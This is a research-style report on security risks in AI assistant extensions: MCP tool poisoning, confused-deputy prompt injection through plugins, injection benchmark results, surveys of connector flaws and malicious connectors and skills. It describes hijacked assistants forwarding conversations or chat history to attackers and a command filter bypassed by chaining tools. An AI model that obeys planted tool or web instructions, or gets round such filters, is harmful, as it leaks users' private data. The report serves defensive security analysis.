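In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions in a tool's description. The user must first connect the attacker's server, but the description can then affect the model even if the model never calls the tool. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) shows that the instructions can also depend on a trigger. In its example, a description tells the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types an ordinary phrase such as "thank you". The trigger could instead be a type of data, such as a financial identifier, so that the model sends nothing until the conversation contains something valuable. Poisoned descriptions are rare in MCP's official registry, but users can also install servers from elsewhere.

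An attacker can also use one extension to make the model misuse another. This is a confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into acting for them. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* compares it to a web page that makes a browser change the firewall settings on the visitor's home router, which the page's author can't reach directly.

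A connected assistant can be a confused deputy in the same way. If text on a web page leads it to open the user's mailbox, the mail service receives a valid access token and a normal request, and nothing in either shows that a stranger's text prompted the request. This can happen even if the connector is well built and honestly run. A single connector, such as GitHub's, can both bring in the hostile text and be misused as a result.

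### What researchers found in the first ChatGPT plugins

Rehberger's May 2023 email demonstration, which used the WebPilot and Zapier plugins, was an early confused deputy attack on ChatGPT. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called it the first working plugin attack he had seen that stole private data. Rehberger had first noticed the problem in a milder form, when text on a web page caused ChatGPT to search for flights with the Expedia plugin. He points out that anyone who controls some of a page's content, not just the page's owner, can plant instructions on it. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* confirmed that hidden text in web pages and PDFs could trigger other plugins.

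Zapier fixed the problem by asking the user to confirm. Rehberger stresses that the service must authenticate the confirmation, meaning it must check that it comes from the user. If opening a link in the chat were enough to confirm, the injected instructions could have ChatGPT open it.

Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes a later demonstration in which a web page caused the Chat With Code plugin to make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public. OpenAI's rules by then called for rejecting plugins that acted without asking the user, yet this one was in the store. Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard way of letting software act on someone's account. He tested only a few and found more with the same weakness, so the problem went beyond one plugin, but his results don't show how common it was.

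Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined the store more systematically. They started with known attacks on websites, phones and smart-home devices, kept those that a plugin, a user or the platform could carry out, and added new ones specific to language models. They then checked the list against 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, and a few later ones. They read each plugin's manifest and interface specification by hand. If a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it and tried the relevant function. They revised the list of attacks as they went and finished at the end of July.

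The resulting framework groups attacks by who is attacking whom. The table shows the main classes and the number of plugins capable of each.

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| Plugin and user | Collect excessive personal data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's account at another service | 27 |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's machine | 2 |
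| Plugin and platform | Take over the model's session | 6 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Plugin and plugin | Influence requests sent to another plugin | 2 |

These are counts of plugins with a risky capability, not of attacks. Iqbal and colleagues note that the risks may come from bugs, careless practice or badly defined interfaces rather than malice.

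One of their live cases is a harmless version of tool poisoning. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction in its own description for ChatGPT to reply in English. When a user had AMZPRO enabled but wasn't using it, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language. A plugin's description could therefore change the model's behavior in conversations unrelated to the plugin.

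Other plugins received requests meant for other services. Lexi Shopper mentioned Amazon in its description, and ChatGPT used it for Amazon purchases even when the user asked for no third-party service. When the researchers enabled plugins from both the beauty retailer Tira and an outside company, Jio, ChatGPT sent requests for Tira to Jio's plugin. AutoInfra, a plugin for managing servers, posed a more direct risk. It asked users to add its key to their machine's list of authorized keys and then share the machine's address, which would let the developer log in.

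### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) showed how an attacker could combine tool poisoning with a confused deputy over MCP. The researchers connected an assistant to a legitimate server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a malicious server of their own that offered a "fact of the day". The malicious tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description containing instructions for the assistant on how to use the WhatsApp tool. When the user next sent a message, the assistant sent it to the attacker's number along with the user's chat history.

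The attack needed only the text of the fact-of-the-day tool's description, so the assistant did not have to call the tool, and a sandbox around the malicious server would not have helped. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* had already warned that servers could change a description after approval, a trick known as a "rug pull".

The host in this test, Cursor, asked the user to approve the outgoing WhatsApp message. The prompt showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, but the user had to scroll right to see the chat history. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), says that the attack exposed data "without user notice or approval". That is slightly too strong, since the user did see a prompt, though a misleading one. The guidance also lists the attack under real-world security issues, but it was a demonstration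 by researchers, not a known theft.

Two days after the original post, Invariant Labs added an experiment that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the assistant leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This attack was harder to achieve, and the researchers had to adapt their wording to the format of the surrounding data. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because of instruction hierarchy training. If so, a poisoned description is the more powerful attack, but a planted message is easier to deliver because anyone with the user's phone number can send one.

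### How often attacks succeed now

COPEX, from October 2026, measures how nine models respond to attacks when the agent program, the tasks and the 16 MCP servers stay the same. Birhan and colleagues created 25 types of attack with five versions of each, and ran every version three times on each model, for a total of 3,375 trials. A program checked the outcome for ten of the attack types, and a language model judged 14 others. For the remaining type, a program checked four versions and a language model judged the fifth.

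Attacks succeeded in 64.4% of trials on average, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. These averages cover more than prompt injection, because the benchmark also includes attacks that the model cannot see. One of them redirects network traffic to an attacker and succeeded every time. The table below gives success rates for four attacks that are closer to the routes described above, with results for four of the models and the average for all nine.

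| Attack | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a file the model reads | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 53.3% |
| Malicious content in a tool's result | 20% | 46.7% | 100% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Tool description that alters what the model sends | 0% | 66.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 43.0% |
| Tool description that demands unnecessary calls | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51.9% |

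Each model's figure in this table comes from only 15 trials. The researchers used settings that make a model's output as repeatable as possible, so the second and third runs of each version add little information. Small differences between models are not meaningful, but a gap between 0% and 100% is unlikely to be chance. The main trials ran without the filters that a commercial host might add.

Newer models do much better in their developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in September, says Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has retired an older injection test called "Connectors" because recent models score too close to the maximum for it to be useful. In a separate test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that encouraged it to disclose private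 information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports a lower score for GPT-6 Sol than for Astra, which comes from the same company. If the tests are comparable, about 14 times as many attacks succeed against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra, so users need to know which model their host runs.

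Anthropic tested Opus 5 for prompt injection in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic has released newer models since.

Both companies also report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside security company. The benchmark estimates how often at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds. The rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For Astra it was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures come from 1,810 attacks across coding, computer use and tool use, with Astra's safeguards on. The companies may not have used the same attacks and safeguards, so the figures are better evidence of each company's progress than of which model is safer.

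*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model is hard, but not impossible, to attack.

### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who can send one email can usually send fifteen. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeded would be:

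P(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In OpenAI's internal tests, 0.21% of indirect attacks on Astra succeeded. At that rate, 15 attempts would give an attacker a 3% chance of at least one success, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. One possible reason is that OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models and in its internal tests, so Astra may be better prepared for those attacks than for attacks from elsewhere.

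The formula also wrongly assumes that all targets are equally vulnerable. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight.

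This is probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard. In an extreme case, if attacks always worked in one scenario out of five and never in the rest, the success rate would be 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 200. Repeating the same kind of attack therefore helps less than the formula suggests. The environment also matters, since all 200 attempts against the same model failed in a constrained coding environment.

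A fixed set of test attacks can't capture how a determined attacker will change tactics after a failure. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, compares two tests of Claude Code. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks, but Rehberger's web-page attack on the same agent worked in most of a small number of tries.

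Both results can be correct. Even if the firm's 720 runs were independent, zero successes would mean only that the true success rate for similar attacks was probably below about 0.4%. The runs provide no estimate for attacks the firm didn't try. Rehberger's attack also worked without telling the model to do anything harmful, so training a model to recognize hostile commands might not have stopped it.

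### How much training and filters have helped

Developers have good evidence that training reduces the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) argues that human testers can't find weaknesses fast enough to keep up with new models, but an automated attacker can. OpenAI rewards the attacker for successful injections and trains its main models to resist them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate is 0.21%, about 18 times lower. The drop on Gray Swan's benchmark, from 27.0% to 8.5%, was proportionally smaller but still substantial, and it was measured using attacks that OpenAI did not write.

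The evidence for filters is more mixed. Safeguards lowered attackers' success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a smaller experiment with eight attack types and four models, Birhan and colleagues used another language model to scan the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results. Together, these scans reduced the average success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%.

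The scans did worse against tool poisoning than that average. Two of the eight attacks used poisoned descriptions, either to alter what the model sent or to make it call unnecessary tools. Their combined success rate across the four models was 65% both without scanning and with both scans. Each result comes from only five runs per model, and a more capable scanner than the one used, Claude Haiku 4.5, might do better. The scanner checked a tool's description only when the tool was first registered, so it would not have checked later changes like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration.

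*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, argues against relying on low success rates because, with millions of interactions a day, even a low rate produces a steady stream of harmful outputs. The study is about jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's safety rules.

The argument applies to indirect injection too, but the relevant number is how many planted attacks assistants read, not how many conversations they have. If an attacker sent the same email to a million people whose assistants read it, a 0.21% success rate would mean 2,100 hijacked assistants, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% rate would mean 37,700. Better training would have protected more than 35,000 people in this example, but the attacker would still have 2,100 victims. According to The Decoder, OpenAI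 acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many planted instructions assistants encounter each day. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the chance of a real breach. A hijacked assistant also does little harm if it has nothing private to read and no account to change.

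## How common are security flaws in published connectors?

A well-built connector can block a harmful request even if an attacker hijacks the model. For example, if the model requests a file outside the permitted folder, the attack fails unless a flaw in the connector's code lets the request through.

Estimates of how many connectors have security flaws range from under 10% to more than 90%, largely because researchers have examined different things and counted different problems. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched published source code for risky patterns. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) sent test requests to servers running on the internet. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) ran servers locally and attacked them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned skills instead of MCP servers.

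| Study | Sample | Main result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry | 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correction | Servers with an apparent high-severity flaw |
| Padilla | 414 live servers on the public internet | 91.8% | Servers without OAuth |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers with at least one working tool | 43% | Servers with a bug that the researchers verified |
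| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces | 26.1% | Skills with a risky pattern, including minor ones |

### Common types of flaw

Web developers have known about most of these flaws for decades:

- Missing authentication means that a server carries out requests from anyone who finds its address.
- Path traversal uses a file path such as `../../etc/passwd` to escape the folder that a tool is supposed to stay in.
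- Command injection is possible when a tool pastes an argument into a system command, so that any extra commands in the argument also run. SQL injection does the same to a database query.
- Token passthrough means that a server forwards a caller's access token to another service, whose records then attribute the server's actions to the caller.
- An unpinned dependency is a library for which the developer has not fixed a version. If an attacker compromises a new release, the connector may install it automatically.

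Another common flaw, server-side request forgery, affects tools that fetch web addresses. An outsider usually can't reach a company's internal network, but a connector running inside it can. If the connector fetches any address it receives, the outsider can use it to send requests to internal systems. This is another confused deputy problem, in which the connector's authority comes from its place on the network.

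Padilla found this flaw in a document-processing server called epwforge. Its `fetch_url` tool accepted any address, including an internal one that machines on Amazon's cloud use to get credentials. A request to that address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 for a baseline request. Padilla took the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the credentials service. He retrieved nothing, so the delay is better evidence that the server tried to connect than that it would have returned credentials. The fix was to restrict the tool to approved domains.

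### What the registry's code shows

Kraishan collected all 21,643 entries in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers. A scanner searched the code for 31 patterns covering eight types of flaw. It flagged 15.2% of the servers for at least one flaw and 11.1% for at least one that Kraishan classed as high severity.

A pattern can show that a program runs system commands, but not whether an attacker can control them. Kraishan therefore checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, 42 for each of the seven types it had detected. The share that were real is the scanner's precision, and multiplying the observed rate by the precision removes the expected false alarms. For command injection, only 7 of the 42 findings were real, a precision of 0.17:

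1.06% observed × 0.17 precision ≈ 0.18%

| Type of flaw | Severity | Observed | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | High | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | Low | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Unrestricted web requests | Medium | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | High | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad access | Medium | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
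| Insecure handling of secrets | Medium | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | High | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | High | 0% | Not measured | Not measured |

The corrected high-severity rates add up to about 7.6%. Adding them is reasonable because few servers have more than one type of flaw. Most of the total comes from three settings that leave a server open: listening on every network interface, accepting requests from any website, and turning authentication off. Kraishan blames these flaws on the defaults in server templates and frameworks, so safer defaults could prevent many of them.

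The 7.6% is probably too low, because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the flaws that the scanner missed. Kraishan also inspected 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real flaws in two of them, both cases of token passthrough. If those 120 files were typical of the 248,817 scanned, the scanner missed flaws in about 4,000 files, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings it reported. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but token passthrough may be much more common than the table suggests.

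#### Is tool poisoning rare?

The scanner found no tool poisoning. Kraishan calculates with 95% confidence that at most 0.027% of servers contain the obvious kind that the scanner can detect. That calculation uses all 14,353 servers, although the scanner recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. If only those 4,238 are counted, the limit rises to about 0.09%.

The scanner looked for obvious wording, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions or hide something from the user. It would miss subtler wording, and there were no real cases to test it on. A remote server can also send a description that differs from the one in its public code, or change the description later, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

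Other studies suggest that obvious poisoning is rare in public registries. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions across four other registries, and most were presented as proofs of concept. Padilla flagged 47 of 414 live servers for tool poisoning, but this category includes tool lists that change during a session, and he has not measured how often his automated checks are wrong. These studies can't rule out a server built to attack a particular company.

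### Why estimates of missing authentication differ

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers he tested, or 91.8%, did not use OAuth. Some of those servers required an API key or a fixed token instead, so the share open to anyone was smaller. In one of his scans, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let a caller use their tools without any credential. He calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated" in his discussion, which is wrong by his own definitions.

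*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the two questions separately in a larger sample. The researchers identified 7,973 live servers by searching two internet-scanning services and sending each candidate the opening message of an MCP session.

| Study | What it examined | No authentication | No OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
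| Kraishan | Source code | 9.6% observed, 6.8% corrected | Not measured |
| Padilla | Live servers | 23% in one scan | 91.8% of those tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live servers | 40.6% | 69.6% |

Padilla's selection method probably raised his OAuth figure. He excluded servers that rejected his initial requests with an authentication error, so well-protected servers were less likely to be in the sample.

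The gap between the code scan and the live scans has other causes. Many registry servers run only on the user's computer and do not need a network login, while both live studies covered only servers reachable over the internet. Kraishan's figure also counts risky settings in code, but an operator can put a server with those settings behind a company login, or turn authentication off on a server whose code is secure.

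A server without authentication is not necessarily dangerous, since one that searches public documentation may not need a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

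Many of these servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 servers in one of Padilla's scans, 193 had disappeared three days later. Counting every live address therefore gives a short-lived experiment as much weight as a service with thousands of users.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common type, found on 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets new applications register themselves automatically. The researchers tested only servers with this feature and excluded 316 servers because of strict corporate access controls, so the results may not apply to other OAuth servers.

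Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities after checking them by hand. They included SQL injection in a document-search server, where a test query produced a much larger response than normal. A test result like this is stronger evidence than a pattern in source code. However, the total doesn't show what share of servers are vulnerable, because one server can have several vulnerabilities.

### Testing whether tools keep their promises

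Ananto and colleagues built ToFu, a program that treats a tool's description as a set of promises and tests whether the tool keeps them. For a tool that promises to read a file "within the workspace", the test works like this:

1. A language model reads the description and chooses relevant checks from a fixed list of 74. In this case, one check is that the tool opens no files outside the workspace.
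2. The model writes some hostile inputs that fit the tool's schema, such as `../../etc/passwd`.
3. A fuzzer, a program that tests software with many altered inputs, varies them and calls the tool repeatedly for 60 seconds.
4. Monitoring code records every file the tool opens. If one is outside the workspace, ToFu reports a violation, even if the tool returned a normal result.

The language model selects the checks but does not decide whether the tool has passed. ToFu can't monitor a tool's operations this way on servers written in JavaScript, so there it mainly checks whether the tool accepts input it should reject.

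ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs were spread across 118 of the 273 servers, but they were not equally serious:

- 115 were cases of reflected output, in which a tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display. This can cause harm if another program shows the text as part of a web page.
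- 58 were cases of log injection, which lets an attacker write false entries in the server's records.
- 64 were path traversal flaws.
- The other 16 included seven request-forgery flaws, five data leaks and three command injections.

About two-thirds of the bugs were reflected output or log injection, whose effect depends on what happens to the text afterwards. So the finding that 43% of servers were affected does not mean that an attacker could steal files from 43% of them. Some of the other bugs had immediate effects. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another shut down terminal sessions it had not opened.

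The sample also leaves out many of the connectors that matter most to office users. Ananto and colleagues began with 13,875 listings and kept Python and JavaScript projects that at least ten GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. Of the 1,404 that offered tools, only 273 ran well enough to test, partly because many of the others needed an outside account or service. A server for Google Workspace stayed in the sample, but only one of its tools worked without a Google account. The study therefore provides little evidence about connectors that read people's mail or company files.

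### How the choice of scanner changes the answer

Ananto and colleagues also ran other security tools on the same 273 servers, and the results varied widely:

| Method | Servers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 reviewing each tool | 119 | 44% |
| ToFu, after manual review | 118 | 43% |
| CodeQL, which searches source code for known weaknesses | 95 | 35% |
| VIPER-MCP, tracing inputs to risky operations | 48 | 18% |
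| Cisco's MCP scanner | 46 | 17% |
| VIPER-MCP, counting only attacks its AI agent carried out | 11 | 4% |

A study of these servers could therefore report a rate of 4% or 44%, depending on which scanner it used. Some of the difference comes from what each scanner checks for. Cisco's, for instance, flags descriptions of powerful tools, such as one that sends email, whether or not the tool has a bug.

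Scanners also differ in how often their reports are correct. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported flaw. They confirmed 83% of the reports from their own scanner, 19% from Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, and neither of the two reports from Cisco's scanner. Their scanner produced 27,123 reports across 10,121 servers, but they confirmed only a sample, so that number is not a count of real flaws.

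Zha and colleagues also found flaws that arise when a model uses two or more tools from the same server. In one case, one tool ran commands but blocked dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files, and a second tool could write files. An attacker could use the second tool to write a script containing `rm` and the first to run it, because the filter checked only the command, not the script's contents.

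The researchers confirmed 19 flaws of this kind on nine of the 100 servers. None of the attacks worked when the researchers used only the last tool in the sequence, so a reviewer who tests each tool separately could miss them all. In another case, an agent could open an attacker's website, click its upload button and upload a private file from the user's computer. The developer of a widely used browser connector at first ruled this outside the project's security scope, but fixed it about two weeks later.

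Researchers also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Zha and colleagues count a tool as flawed if it runs any command its caller sends, while Ananto and colleagues exclude tools whose stated purpose is to run code. VIPER-MCP recorded a successful attack on a tool for running AppleScript, a language for automating Macs, because the tool ran a command that read a system file. ToFu called the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported no flaw, because the tool's purpose was to run scripts.

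### The dispute over MCP's local transport

OX Security, a security company, and Anthropic had a similar disagreement in April 2026. It concerned stdio, the method by which a host starts a local MCP server and exchanges messages with it. The host's settings contain a command for starting the server, for example:

```json
{ "command": "npx", "args": ["notes-server"] }
```

With these settings, the host uses `npx`, a standard developer tool, to run a package called `notes-server`. If an attacker can change the settings, the host will run the attacker's command instead.

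OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability". The company argues that MCP's official software kits pass the command on without checking it, so every developer who uses them inherits the problem. OX ran commands on six live platforms and got nine of 11 MCP registries to accept a test entry that simulated a malicious server. OX wants the kits to run only commands in a manifest or on an approved list.

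Anthropic declined to change the design. According to OX, the company called the behaviour "expected", described this way of starting servers as a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking input. Tom's Hardware also reported that Anthropic had called the behaviour "expected".

The Model Context Protocol's own security policy takes a similar position. It says that a host and its local server may run with equivalent privileges, and it does not count attacks between them as vulnerabilities. This only partly answers OX, whose main concern is that an outsider might choose which program the host starts. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic later added a warning to the policy that stdio should be used with caution. The blog also reports that Google had no near-term plans for a fix in its coding agent, Gemini CLI, and that Cursor called the behaviour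 intentional because users must accept changes to the settings.

Anthropic is right that a local transport has to start programs, and users who edit their own settings gain no power they didn't already have. The danger arises when an application lets other people change those settings, for instance through a public web form, or when an agent edits its own settings after reading hostile text. OX reports that an attack of the second kind on the code editor Windsurf required no action from the user.

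OX has a point too, since its list of affected products includes ten that turned this feature into a vulnerability. When so many developers make the same mistake, a safer default would probably help. But an approved list of commands might not be enough. Upsonic, one of the affected products, already had one, and attackers could get around it by changing the arguments passed to `npx`.

OX's estimate of "up to 200,000" vulnerable instances is a poor guide to how many servers an outsider could attack. OX counted only about 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and whether an attacker can change the command depends on the application.

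### How common are flaws in skills?

Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced the format. After removing duplicates, very short files and skills whose repositories no longer existed, they analysed 31,132. Their system flagged 8,126 of these, or 26.1%.

The system first searched each skill for risky code and suspicious instructions. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reviewed the skills this search picked out. To measure the error rate, two researchers independently labelled 200 skills without seeing the system's results. The system found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged eight of the 137 safe ones. Its precision (the share of flagged skills that were vulnerable) was 86.7%, its recall (the share of vulnerable skills it flagged) was 82.5%, and its specificity (the share of safe skills it did not flag) was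 94.2%.

Unlike Kraishan's correction, theirs accounts for both false alarms and missed flaws:

(observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

= (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) ÷ (0.825 + 0.942 − 1) ≈ 26.5%

The two kinds of error almost cancel out. Allowing for other sources of uncertainty, the researchers put the true rate between 23% and 30%.

That range still includes many minor problems. Nearly half of the flagged skills had only low-severity issues, such as unpinned dependencies. Another 8.1% of all skills had medium-severity patterns, such as sending data to an outside address, and 5.2% had high-severity patterns, such as collecting credentials. Liu and colleagues describe the high-severity group as likely malicious, but when they manually reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills, they found clear signs of malice in only 23. They also ran 25 skills that the system had flagged with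 high confidence, and 72% behaved in an exploitable way.

Some skills are risky because of their purpose. A skill for testing a company's defences may need to look for passwords, for example. The system flagged 67.4% of security skills in a smaller sample, but the researchers estimate that only about 21% had actual vulnerabilities.

Results for skills also depend heavily on the scanner, so a single scanner's "safe" or "unsafe" label is weak evidence. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on about 67,000 skills from ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent. At least one scanner flagged 53% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.7%. In *After the Party* (2026), which also covers OpenClaw skills, three scanners disagreed on 38% of the listings they all checked.

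### Do stars or regular maintenance predict safety?

A server's star count is a poor guide to its safety. Kraishan found almost no correlation between stars and the number of flaws the scanner detected. The scanner found high-severity flaws in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and in 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth, which had the highest rate. Between these groups, the rate rose and fell with no clear pattern.

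Popularity looks like a more useful sign of security after accounting for a project's size and age. In Kraishan's statistical model, the odds of a high-severity finding are about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for an otherwise identical server with none. But popular servers also tend to have more code. In the same model, ten times as many files multiplies the odds by about 4.6, which would cancel most of that advantage. Part of the increase may come from false alarms, since the scanner has more chances to raise them in more code.

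Recent maintenance doesn't predict safety in either study. Servers updated in the previous 180 days were about as likely to have high-severity findings as other servers. Liu and colleagues found flaws in 41.4% of skills updated in the previous 90 days and 43.7% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that developers mostly update skills to add features, not to review security. Flaws were somewhat less common, but still common, in skills from repositories with more than 100 stars, at 35.2% compared with 46.1% for less popular ones.

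Some technical details are more closely associated with flaws. Kraishan's scanner found high-severity flaws in 44.2% of servers that declared an outdated connection method called SSE, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement. Servers whose registry entries had changed silently also had nearly three times the odds of such a finding. Among skills, 40.6% of those with scripts had a flaw, compared with 24.2% of those with only written instructions. These signs can help a reviewer decide what to check first, but most of the servers and skills the scanners flagged did not have them.

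## What attacks and breaches have come through plugins?

Attackers have reached real users either by publishing malicious extensions or by breaking into connectors run by legitimate companies. The largest numbers in news reports are counts of uploads and downloads rather than victims. In the best-measured breach, an attacker compromised 56 customer projects at the German web host Mittwald.

### Malicious connectors

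In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a connector for the email service Postmark, was secretly copying its users' mail to an outsider. Companies use Postmark to send automated messages such as receipts and password resets. Koi described the connector as the first malicious MCP server seen in real use, according to CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2025), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency response team.

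The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, according to Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem*. In version 1.0.16, its developer added one line of code that BCC'd every email to an address at giftshop.club. The copied emails included password resets, invoices and internal memos. Koi's monitoring software flagged the package because the new version behaved differently.

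Techzine writes that the copying went on for months, but BeyondMachines, a cybersecurity site, says it began in September 2025. If the later date is right, the copying had gone on for about four weeks at most when CERT.at published its bulletin on September 29. The number of downloads is only a rough measure of the damage, since a company that installs the package once could have thousands of messages copied.

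Narrower permissions would not have helped, because the connector needed permission to send email. A firewall that let it contact only Postmark would probably not have stopped the copies either, since the connector sent them through Postmark. An approval prompt would have shown the recipients the model had chosen, but not the one the connector added afterwards.

Other malicious connectors install conventional malware. UpGuard, a security company, describes a February 2026 case in which criminals targeted an MCP server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker. The criminals, who were behind the SmartLoader malware, spent three months building five fake GitHub accounts, which copied one another's projects to resemble a community of developers. They then got a modified version of the server into a public registry. It worked like the original but also installed a program that stole browser passwords,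 cloud logins and cryptocurrency wallets. A July campaign spread SmartLoader through fake skills and fake MCP servers, according to RH-ISAC's *New AgentBaiting Campaign Delivers SmartLoader Via Fake AI Skills and MCP Servers*.

### The 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub

In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. The first malicious skill appeared on January 27, according to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by a Chinese antivirus company's response team. On January 31, seven accounts uploaded 386 more.

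Koi (2026) made the campaign public the next day. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, working with his own OpenClaw agent, had checked all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and confirmed that 341 were malicious.

Most of these skills had a "Prerequisites" section in their instructions that asked the user to install a helper program first. The malware was in that program rather than in the skill. Windows users got a password-protected ZIP file, which automated virus scanners can't look inside. Mac users had to paste a Terminal command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

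Three of the 341 skills did contain harmful code. Two, both tools for a prediction market, gave the attacker remote control of the computer when someone ran a search. The third, a fake weather tool, sent the agent's file of access keys to an outside address.

Counts of malicious skills on ClawHub vary. Antiy CERT found at least 1,184 by February 5, including many that the marketplace had already removed. On February 16, Koi raised its count to 824, more than double its earlier figure. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

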